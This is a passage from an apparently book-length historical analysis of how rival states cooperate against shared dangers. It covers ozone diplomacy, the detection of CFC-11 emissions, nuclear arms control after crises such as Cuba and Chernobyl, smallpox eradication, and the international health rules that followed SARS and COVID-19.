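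Others explain the treaty by the interests of chemical companies. American producers had already lost most of their aerosol market, so they had less to lose from new rules than European producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them in quantity unless governments restricted CFCs everywhere. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it resumed that work and came out in favour of international limits. Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that this broke the companies' united front, and that many observers suspected DuPont of trying to create a market it expected to win.

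The strongest support for this view comes from after 1987. Falkner shows that by the early 1990s the two sides had nearly reversed positions. ICI had moved decisively into chlorine-free substitutes, while DuPont and the French company Atochem had also invested in HCFCs, which still do some damage to ozone. Most European governments then pressed for an early end to HCFCs, while the American and French governments were more reluctant. They all had access to the same science, but their positions followed their companies' products.

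But DuPont's head start was small. In 1989 it expected to begin selling the main new refrigerant several months before ICI. Commercial interest also does not easily explain why DuPont refused on 4 March 1988 to stop making CFCs, then agreed to on 24 March. The only large change between those dates was the trends report. The company had promised in 1975 to respond to such evidence, and by 1988 it could afford to do so.

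Karen Litfin, a political scientist, accepts that knowledge mattered but thinks that Haas has misunderstood how. Her book *Ozone discourses* (1994) gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", who interpret scientific findings for people who make policy. Her case against Haas runs roughly as follows:

1. If an epistemic community brought about the treaty, its members should have agreed on the science before governments acted, and their agreement should have pointed to a policy.
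2. In 1987 the cause of the Antarctic hole was unsettled, and both sides could cite the same assessment, one for a freeze and the other for deep cuts.
3. The outcome therefore depended on who framed the findings most persuasively, and not on the findings themselves or on the posts that experts held.

According to a review published by the India Environment Portal (1995), she sees knowledge and power as acting on each other, so that influence comes from the ability to frame information. The ozone hole fits this view well. Although nobody could yet explain it and it was not on the agenda, it made a precautionary treaty much easier to defend.

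Haas could reply that his community always included people who did the framing. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his work, lists Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte, alongside the scientists Rowland, Molina, Farman and Paul Crutzen (who had raised the alarm about smoke after a nuclear war). This answers Litfin but weakens the theory. If the chief American negotiator belonged to the community, its influence on the American position is unsurprising, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim. Another critic, David Toke, argued that Haas credits experts with too much influence at the expense of interest groups and social movements. Claire Dunlop defends Haas in *Epistemic Communities*, where she says she thinks Toke misread the philosophical origins of the approach.

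Governments seem to have needed experts to learn of the danger at all, because nobody can see or feel a thinner ozone layer. How fast each government then moved depended heavily on what its industry stood to lose. In Britain, the influence of experts is hard to separate from that of industry. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, came to support much deeper cuts in CFCs, after a panel of British scientists had confirmed the danger and while ICI was investing in substitutes.

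### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

The Montreal Protocol relies on countries to report their own production and trade. By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, apart from minor exemptions. The members reported that they had, but measurements of the atmosphere exposed the cheating.

CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow insulating foam, stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average, and winds spread it around the world. Scientists can therefore estimate global emissions from a few clean-air stations:

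emissions = natural loss − observed fall in the stock.

The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 around 2012. Dividing that by the gas's atmospheric lifetime of 52 years gives a natural loss of about 106,000 tonnes a year. If the stock falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 56,000. Old foam and discarded refrigerators still leaked about that much, so steady emissions at that level were no cause for alarm.

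In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Changes in atmospheric circulation explained part of the slowdown, but they estimated that emissions had also risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. Somebody was almost certainly making CFC-11 again, probably in eastern Asia. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted to its investigators that they used it.

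A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located much of the source. They used measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. The instruments recorded a spike when the wind blew from a factory region, and weather models traced the path the air had taken. Several groups ran separate models and got similar answers. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for between 40 and 60 per cent of the global rise.

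The Chinese government inspected foam makers and chemical plants, seized illegal stocks and promised to expand its own monitoring, though officials doubted that the violations were as large as the measurements implied. In 2020 a Chinese court convicted an insulation company for using CFC-11. Two more studies, published in *Nature* in 2021, found that global emissions had dropped by roughly a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

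None of this required China to admit an inspector. Its government could dispute the interpretation, but it could not withhold the data the way Soviet scientists had withheld their measurements of smoke. Because the results were public, every treaty member knew that the others had seen them. Like verification in Norland's case, outside measurement also reduces what a state loses if its rival cheats.

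The method has limits. About half of the rise remained unexplained because too few stations covered the rest of the world, and the rise had begun about five years before Montzka's team reported it. Foam also traps much of the gas, so the measured emissions understated how much CFC-11 the factories had made. Most importantly, the method works because CFC-11 escapes, lasts for decades and has no natural source. Governments cannot rely on air samples taken abroad to detect activity that leaves no trace outside the building where it happens.

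### Adler on the spread of arms control ideas

Emanuel Adler, a political scientist who wrote for the same special issue as Haas, studied experts whose central claims nobody could test by measurement. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) he traced the idea of nuclear arms control from a group of American experts to the Soviet Union and then into the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders based their expectations about one on theories and abstract models.

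The treaty rests on the theory that missile defences can leave both rivals less safe than if neither had built them. If one state can shield its cities, its rival will fear that it can no longer retaliate and will build more missiles to get through the shield. American strategists worked out this reasoning in the late 1950s and 1960s, and discussed it with Soviet scientists at Pugwash conferences and other unofficial meetings. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey in 1967, Kosygin could not see what was wrong with defending one's own people, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

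The ozone experts formed a network across several countries while the science was still developing, whereas the experts Adler studied first formed a community within the United States. The American government then adopted their ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to Soviet experts and officials largely through contact with Americans. Adler also found that the American community consisted of several factions that disagreed about much but had common ground against outside opponents. If he is right, an epistemic community needs less internal agreement than the ozone case might suggest, and can form entirely within one rival state.

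It is harder to show that the idea persuaded the Soviet leaders. They had other reasons to sign, including the poor performance of their own missile defences around Moscow and the fear that American technology would pull ahead. According to Danilevich, the General Staff was planning for a first strike in the year of the treaty. Adler's account best fits the scientists and diplomats who dealt with Americans, and the practice of negotiating limits, which both governments kept up for decades. It fits the officers who held the war plans much less well. The Americans had no way to test whether Soviet generals believed in stability, as air samples could test whether a country was making CFC-11.

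## Crises and accidents that changed leaders' minds

About a decade passed between American strategists developing the theory of arms control and the Soviet Union signing an agreement. Governments sometimes move faster after a disaster or a narrow escape. Political scientists call such an occurrence a focusing event, a term John Kingdon coined in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem to the front of a government's attention. Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains. His focusing events are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal possible harm to a particular place or group, and the public and policy makers learn of them at almost the same time. COVID-19 does not fit, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something like it. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because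 many disasters change nothing, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will lead to change.

A focusing event may add very little evidence about the danger itself. Suppose that a slab falls from the rock wall above Norland and Sarn one night, and water runs through the lower streets of both capitals. The geologists already thought the wall was weak, but the ministers now drop their other business. They have seen water in streets they know and people in the other capital running for the hills. In the assurance game, each government gave the other a 40 per cent chance of stopping, so both kept blasting. If a government that is ready to stop is twice as likely to evacuate its capital as one that means to continue, seeing Sarn's evacuation raises Norland's estimate to 57 per cent, which is enough for Norland to stop.

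Birkland's requirement that everyone learn of the event together also matters here, because Sarn's ministers know that Norland watched them run. The flood therefore has some of the same effect as the two geologists reading their reports at one table. But it could instead make the two states trust each other less if Norland concluded that Sarn had blown the slab loose on purpose.

### Fallout and the test ban, 1954–1963

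Some leaders feared the hydrogen bomb before the public had heard of any accident with one. On 12 March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation, and his colleagues made him retract the statement within weeks. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, believed that safety depended on staying ahead, and that staying ahead required testing.

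The United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March. Its yield was 15 megatons, where planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The fireball touched a coral reef and drew up crushed coral, which fell downwind as radioactive ash. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961 caused far less fallout because its fireball never reached the ground. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, two days late in some places. The ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*, 14 miles outside the closed zone. They received about 290 roentgens; the Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9. One of the fishermen died that September.

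The US government had wanted to keep the details secret, but the news came out after the boat returned to port on 14 March. American officials would not tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash, but Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, and its newspapers soon published what the fallout contained. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

The American government considered a halt to testing and decided against it. On 30 April the Joint Chiefs advised that Moscow could use a pause to wipe out the American lead and then break the agreement. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that it was "a matter of despair" to look ahead to only more and more bombs, according to a record in the ICAAD collection of documents on the Marshall Islands tests. He also liked the idea of a moratorium because it would put the Russians "on the spot", according to the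 National Security Archive's history of the test ban (2003). By November, a representative of the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had suggested proposing a moratorium that Moscow was certain to refuse, but Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, turned this down. In February 1955 Eisenhower said the United States saw nothing to gain from a separate test ban, according to a government chronology also held by ICAAD.

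The Bravo test frightened the public within weeks, but it took four years and further developments to change American policy. Eisenhower's new science advisers worked out how a test ban might be checked. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under heavy pressure. Eisenhower, British prime minister Harold Macmillan and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then agreed to send scientists to Geneva to study whether each side could detect the other's tests.

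The scientists met that summer and compared four methods of detecting nuclear explosions: sampling the air, listening for sound waves, recording earth tremors and picking up electromagnetic pulses. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Moscow and London did the same. All three governments rushed through final tests in September and October and then stopped.

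The Geneva report had not settled who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection, and the talks on a permanent ban stalled over these questions for years. Eisenhower wanted inspectors partly because they would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wanted them kept out, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "a relatively weak position". In late 1959 the American and British governments also cited new American data suggesting that the Geneva scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but the data turned out to be misleading. Khrushchev broke the moratorium in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the two sides carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. By early 1963 the Americans would have accepted five or six inspections a year and the Soviet side two or three, but they still could not agree on a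 number.

The treaty that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. It needed no inspectors because governments could detect atmospheric tests from outside the testing country, much as scientists later traced CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. It also required the military to give up little. The Joint Chiefs supported it in the Senate on condition that underground testing continue, and the superpowers made such tests routine.

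Fear of fallout was one of several motives for the test ban. Kennedy and his advisers hoped above all to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. Averell Harriman, the US negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing by making it look like the only country refusing to cooperate. Fallout from testing was also a smaller danger than nuclear war. A 2001 US government study tentatively estimated that fallout had caused more than 11,000 American deaths, a grave harm but far short of a catastrophic risk. The test ban shows that rivals can agree to stop something that poisons both of them when they can keep its military benefit.

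### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In 1962 Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba to protect it from an American invasion and to narrow the American nuclear lead. Fyodor Burlatsky, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee and knew Khrushchev personally, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* in the late 1980s that Khrushchev had not thought beyond his first step. Kennedy's decision to blockade the island surprised Khrushchev.

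On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy as a man who shared his problem. In the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he said he valued that Kennedy seemed to have "some understanding of the situation" and a sense of responsibility. He compared the crisis to a knot in a rope that would tighten as both men pulled. Burlatsky thought that Khrushchev felt the threat of nuclear attack and wanted Kennedy to feel it too. On 27 October, as Burlatsky left the Central Committee building, a colleague asked whether he had sent his family to the countryside.

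Khrushchev withdrew the missiles on 28 October. Kennedy replied the same day that the two of them might now make progress on disarmament "as we step back from danger", and gave priority to proliferation and a test ban, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. Each leader had told the other directly that he feared a war. Such statements can be bargaining tactics, but both men had also made difficult concessions. Khrushchev retreated in public, and Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. They probably came closer to common knowledge of the danger that weekend than their successors did in the 1970s.

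Few people besides Kennedy and Khrushchev came out of the Cuban missile crisis with a shared sense of the danger. Kennedy kept secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so most Americans and many Soviet officers saw only that the Soviet Union had backed down. Fyodor Burlatsky, who had been an adviser to Khrushchev, said he learned that Americans had felt the same fear only when he met some of them at Harvard years later.

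His account contains other errors. He said that everyone at the Harvard meeting agreed there had been no nuclear warheads in Cuba, and he doubted that Soviet officers had shot down an American U-2 spy plane there on 27 October. Later Soviet and Russian testimony established that the warheads were there and that Soviet officers had fired without Moscow's approval. These facts strengthen his conclusion that nobody can control a nuclear crisis.

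The crisis had also exposed how slowly the two governments communicated. The American embassy in Moscow received Khrushchev's letter of 26 October at 4:43 in the afternoon, but Washington did not have the full text until some eleven hours later. On 20 June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct link, a pair of teletype circuits, which began working on 30 August. The hotline did not require either side to accept inspectors, trust the other or give up weapons. It would have been useful even to a government that blamed the other side entirely for the crisis.

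### Able Archer and *The Day After*

In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on alert. The Soviet general Andrian Danilevich's account differs from the Politburo papers on how frightened Moscow was. In 1984 American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not seriously expected an attack, but a 1990 review for the White House concluded that the danger had been real.

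President Reagan heard about the Soviet alarm only the following spring, mainly through Britain, which had an agent in the KGB. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. This is the clearest case of a crisis teaching a leader that the other side was also frightened, but Reagan had recognized some of that fear months before the reports about Able Archer reached him. On 18 November 1983, he wrote in his diary that the Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to reassure them.

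Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before about 100 million other Americans did. He wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". The film contained no new evidence, so any effect it had on him came only from its vividness. He concluded that the United States must have a deterrent and make sure that nuclear war never happened, which he had already believed for years. He gave a markedly friendlier speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, but he also went ahead with deploying the new missiles in Europe that had helped to frighten Soviet leaders. The film and the war scare probably affected his tone and his wish to talk, but they had little visible effect on his weapons programmes.

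### Chernobyl and the notification convention

Before Chernobyl, Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. In a 1994 interview quoted in Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, he said he knew the report on nuclear winter when he took charge of the Soviet arsenal in March 1985. In January 1986 he announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Two of the officials most attached to parity with the United States drafted it, and Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, considered it part of a propaganda campaign.

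On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that officials first told the Politburo that the fire was out, the core was cooling and nobody needed to leave the nearby town. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation. By 12 May more than 10,000 people were in hospital, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness.

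Gorbachev told the Politburo on 5 June that "one or two accidents like this" would be worse than a total nuclear war, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev (*CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*). He put the lost production at 1.8 billion roubles so far, and the cost of the site at about 2 billion more. The comparison was badly wrong, since a nuclear war would also destroy the cities, but it shows what was on his mind. He was scolding officials in private, so he had less reason to think about his public image than in his later interviews. In July he complained that neither civil defence nor the medical services had been ready (*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session*, 1986), and a country unprepared for one reactor fire could hardly expect to cope with an attack by thousands of warheads.

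Gorbachev also linked the Chernobyl accident to the danger of nuclear weapons when he addressed foreign audiences. In his *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986) to Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), he asked readers to imagine what weapons built for destruction would do if a peaceful power station could cause such harm. He proposed an international system for reporting accidents and asked the United States to join his moratorium on nuclear tests.

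Washington accepted the reporting system but would not join the moratorium. In a 14 May statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House had already backed prompt reporting of accidents and rejected Gorbachev's "unfounded charges". American officials mostly saw Chernobyl as a lesson about Soviet secrecy. Matlock called Moscow's handling of it a "PR fiasco", advised against exploiting it too openly, and warned that anti-nuclear feeling would grow in the West unless the government led public opinion.

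Experts from 62 countries drafted the reporting agreement in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, only five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). Under Article 2, a state must immediately tell any country that may be affected what happened, when and where (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

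Governments could move so quickly because the ideas already existed. The IAEA had produced voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help in 1983 and 1984, as Szasz notes in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1986). Chernobyl led governments to turn this advice into a binding duty. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons, but all five nuclear powers of the time said they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities.

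Gorbachev has been consistent about how Chernobyl affected him. He told *Der Spiegel* that the accident had given the leadership a fairly precise idea of what a nuclear war would do, and that political and ethical reasons for disarmament had weighed more than economic ones (Mohr and Schepp 2015, *If you don't get rid of nuclear weapons, then sooner or later*). The Cold War historian Zubok largely agrees. He argues that Gorbachev's circle had seen disarmament mainly as a way out of the deadlock with the West, and came to see it as a moral duty after Chernobyl. When officers ran a simulated attack for him, Gorbachev refused to press the button even for practice, whereas Brezhnev had trembled but pressed it.

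### Economic strain, new leaders and the build-up after Cuba

The shocks may have mattered less than other changes at about the same time, of which the Soviet economy is the one usually cited. Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want cuts, but it does not explain why he was willing to cut more than the Americans did. Before his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities", which is hard to square with his claim in 2015 that economics was secondary. But Brezhnev had gone on building missiles in a stagnating economy, and Zubok dates the serious pressure on the budget to the end of 1988, after most of the important concessions. Soviet designers also calculated that they could counter Reagan's planned missile defences for a tenth of their cost to the Americans.

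A new leader is a better explanation. Gorbachev had no career in the arms industry to defend, and Zubok gives his personality and his hopes for reform more weight than any outside event. His January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons supports this, since it came three months before Chernobyl. After the accident, he was willing to give up more for that goal. In September Soviet negotiators accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time, and at Reykjavik in October he offered to halve the heavy missiles that the Soviet military prized most. Neither the leader nor the economy had changed since January, which is decent evidence that the accident had some effect. It is not conclusive, because he had also first met Reagan the previous November and had been gaining confidence and allies all year.

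Gorbachev also had the power to act on his beliefs. In May 1987 a young West German, Mathias Rust, landed a light aircraft beside the Kremlin. Nobody was hurt, but the landing mattered because it let Gorbachev make changes he already wanted. He used the embarrassment to remove the defence minister, and more than 150 officers lost their posts.

Neither new leaders nor economic change can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a limited test ban after the Cuban missile crisis, because the same two leaders governed before and after it and neither economy had changed much. *Back from the Brink* (2011), Stephen Weil's undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University, uses this continuity to examine the crisis's effect on Khrushchev. It compares his behaviour towards the United States in each year from 1955 to 1963 with what the nuclear balance, Soviet domestic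 politics and the quarrel with China would each predict. It concludes that the crisis changed Khrushchev's beliefs, and that leaders seldom revise such beliefs without an event of that size. The quarrel with China remains a strong rival explanation for the test ban, because Khrushchev accepted a limited treaty only in mid-1963, when that quarrel was at its height, but it does not explain the hotline.

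Soviet policy after the crisis is a much greater problem for the claim that Cuba brought the superpowers together. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 a decade later. According to Burlatsky, Khrushchev had come to feel that nobody could use nuclear weapons, but he fell from power in 1964, and Brezhnev simply continued on the course already set. Many in Moscow concluded from the crisis that the Soviet Union had given way because it was weaker. Khan and Jacobs found a similar pattern in India and Pakistan, where both sides learned how dangerous their crisis was but drew different lessons about how to prevent another.

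### When a shock brings rivals together

Some shocks drove the superpowers apart. In the spring of 1960 negotiators were close to an agreement that would have banned all but small underground nuclear tests. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside Soviet territory, which ended the chance of settling the agreement at the Paris summit that month.

| Shock | Who was in danger | What leaders blamed | What followed |
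|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Anyone downwind | Fallout itself | Ban on atmospheric tests after nine years |
| U-2, 1960 | Soviet Union | American spying | Talks stalled |
| Cuba, 1962 | Both superpowers | Each other, but also slow messages and loss of control | Hotline after eight months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet Union and much of Europe | Reactor, operators and secrecy | Notification convention after five months |

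A shared danger seems to have been necessary, but it was not enough. France and China were exposed to the same fallout as other countries but refused to sign the test ban, because they had not finished developing their own bombs and the ban would have set them back much more than it did the superpowers.

Leaders are more likely to see a danger as shared when they can trace it to a technology rather than to the rival's intentions. Fallout drifted over allies and enemies alike, and nobody thought Moscow had blown up its own reactor at Chernobyl to hurt the West. The U-2 flight was deliberate, so it made the Soviets more afraid of the United States but not of any danger the two countries shared. The Cuban missile crisis fits this pattern only partly, because each side blamed the other for starting it, but they reached agreement on the dangers that neither had intended.

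The remedy also has to be feasible, as the test ban shows most clearly. The same leaders, with the same fear of fallout and war, failed to agree on a comprehensive ban that needed inspectors, then agreed within weeks on a limited ban without them. Having a remedy already worked out also saves time, as the IAEA's guidelines did in 1986.

These conditions rest on a handful of cases, and people remember those cases partly because an agreement followed. Historians have written less about near misses that led to no agreement. Most of the agreements also required little of either side. They set up a telegraph line, created a duty to report accidents, and banned nuclear tests except those held underground. The main exception is the treaty of December 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Gorbachev even gave up the Oka for it, though that missile's range was too short for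 the treaty to cover.

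## Why pandemics have both united and divided rivals

Within days of the Chernobyl accident, other countries knew where the radiation had come from. A new disease is harder to trace because it may spread for weeks before a doctor notices it, and the government best placed to find its origin may also be the one most embarrassed by the answer.

Rivals can suffer the same disaster without agreeing on what caused it. Suppose a fever kills thousands of people in both Norland and Sarn. Norland's doctors think Sarn's tunnellers drove infected rats out of the mountain, while Sarn's doctors think traders brought the fever from the coast. The deaths are common knowledge between the two governments, but Norland wants Sarn to stop digging, and Sarn wants to quarantine traders. Norland's ministers also wonder whether Sarn knew about the rats and kept quiet. If they decide it did, they will trust Sarn's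 promises about the lake less, so the fever could make the tunnelling race worse even though it frightened both sides.

### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its common form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. By the 1950s vaccination had nearly eliminated it from Europe and North America, but it was still widespread in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. According to the Science History Institute, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a worldwide campaign in 1953. Smallpox was not a public-health priority for the United States, which thought the campaign too expensive and complicated, or for the Soviet Union, which had walked out of the WHO.

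The Soviet Union revived the idea of eradicating smallpox when it returned to the WHO. As Manela recounts in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov went to the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis in May 1958 with the first Soviet delegation in ten years. He opened by quoting Thomas Jefferson's hope that future nations would know smallpox only from history. His main argument was that a single worldwide campaign would be cheaper than vaccinating everyone at home for ever. The Soviet Union had stamped out its own smallpox by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates.

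The Americans said little about the smallpox plan, which looked like a Soviet bid for influence. They were paying for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviets had no part. For several years the smallpox programme had between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

President Lyndon Johnson changed the American position in May 1965. By then mosquitoes had grown resistant to the insecticide DDT and the malaria campaign was failing. American epidemiologists had come to think smallpox was a better target, because it had no animal host, nearly everyone infected showed symptoms, and a good vaccine already existed. The Vietnam War was also damaging America's reputation, and Johnson's advisers wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill.

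The smallpox campaign began in earnest in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. Soviet officials objected to his appointment at first, since the programme had been their idea, but the head of their delegation later told him they had checked him out and would support him. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used. The United States gave about 190 million doses, $25 million in direct payments and a large share of the WHO's ordinary budget. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and a commission certified the disease's eradication in December 1979.

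None of this required a shared fear of catastrophe. Smallpox still killed about two million people a year in the mid-1960s, but very few of them were American or Soviet. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the American cost of keeping the disease out at $15–20 million a year, so it was more a nuisance than a threat. Johnson did say that while smallpox existed anywhere, "no country is safe from it". But one of his officials, defending health aid to a domestic audience, appealed to "hard-headed self-interest" and argued that disease bred communism. The Soviets hoped to show off their success in disease control, while their military was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

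A government that donated smallpox vaccine lost almost nothing if its rival donated none, so, unlike Norland and Sarn, it had no reason to wait until it was sure its rival would donate too. Health ministers also had an exact target. They knew the savings would come when cases reached zero, just as the Magdeburg students knew where the threshold lay.

The two governments did need a way to avoid fighting over the credit. Manela argues that the WHO provided one, because neither superpower would have conceded the credit to the other but both could let the organisation have it. After approving the programme, their leaders also gave it little attention, which left mid-level officials free to solve problems quietly, including faults in the Soviet vaccine. Henderson later remembered the collaboration as almost entirely smooth, but Manela found from the archives that it was more fraught. Other governments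 mattered too. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, stress the intense diplomacy behind the programme and the work of bringing in national governments through the WHO's regional offices.

CSIS offers the campaign as a model for rivals facing today's dangers. It probably works as a model when a rival's help is useful and its cheating does little harm, but it is a much weaker guide to dangers that each side can reduce only by giving something up.

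### SARS and the rules of 2005

In November 2002, people in Guangdong, in southern China, began falling ill with an unusual pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Officials told the public little. China first reported the outbreak to the WHO on 11 February 2003, citing 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangzhou checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

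Military hospitals in Beijing kept their SARS patients out of the official count until Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to the media in April. On 20 April the government raised the city's total from 37 cases to 339 and dismissed both the health minister and the mayor. SARS eventually infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

In 2004 the Chinese government opened a computer system through which hospitals could report listed diseases directly to the national disease-control centre, so local officials could no longer hold back the news. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China in 2013, the government told the WHO on 31 March and shared the virus's genetic sequences at once. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also built up a large office in Beijing and trained Chinese epidemiologists.

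China had broken no international rule by keeping quiet about SARS. The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had agreed in 1995 to revise them but had made slow progress. After SARS they finished the job in two years, adopting new regulations in May 2005 that took effect in June 2007. The main duties have deadlines:

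- A government must be able to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours of hearing about it.
- It must then ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it well spread to other countries? Could it well lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
- It must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and any new type of human influenza.
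- If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else and asks about it, the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.
- A government that goes well beyond WHO advice in restricting travel or trade must explain itself to the WHO within 48 hours.

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency even if the affected country objects. The WHO can also act on reports from sources other than the country's government. This works a little like the Swedish instruments that detected Chernobyl, since a government that expects to be found out has less reason to hide an outbreak. But the regulations contain no penalties. They require governments to report the source of a danger only "where possible", and they give the WHO no right to enter a country to look for it.

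Like Chernobyl, SARS had some of the features that help a shock bring rivals together. The disease spread across borders, nobody accused Beijing of releasing it, and the remedy was mostly a duty to report outbreaks. The epidemic was also small, with only a few confirmed cases and no deaths in the United States, so Washington had little reason to look for someone to blame.

### COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin

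COVID-19 has killed more than 1.1 million Americans by the official count. China has reported about 120,000 deaths, but independent estimates of deaths in the wave after it ended strict controls in December 2022 range from about one million to nearly two million. The pandemic did not bring the two countries together, which suggests that a catastrophic shared harm is not enough to unite rivals.

The post-SARS rules worked only in part. On 31 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia, and the WHO picked it up. The WHO asked Beijing for information on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January. By most accounts, local officials had kept early cases out of the direct reporting system. Several Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome within days, but no one released it publicly until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai did so without official permission.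 The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

On 24 January 2020, President Donald Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping, China's leader, for China's transparency about the new coronavirus. The two governments began to quarrel in March, as the virus spread through American cities. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan, and within days Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus".

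Three accounts of the origin have since competed, and they point to different culprits and different remedies.

| Account | Who would be at fault | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The virus passed from animals to people, probably at a Wuhan market | Traders and the officials who regulated them | Control of the wildlife trade |
| It escaped from a Wuhan laboratory | The laboratory, its regulators and perhaps its American funders | Limits on risky experiments |
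| It came to China from abroad | Another country | Nothing that China needs to do |

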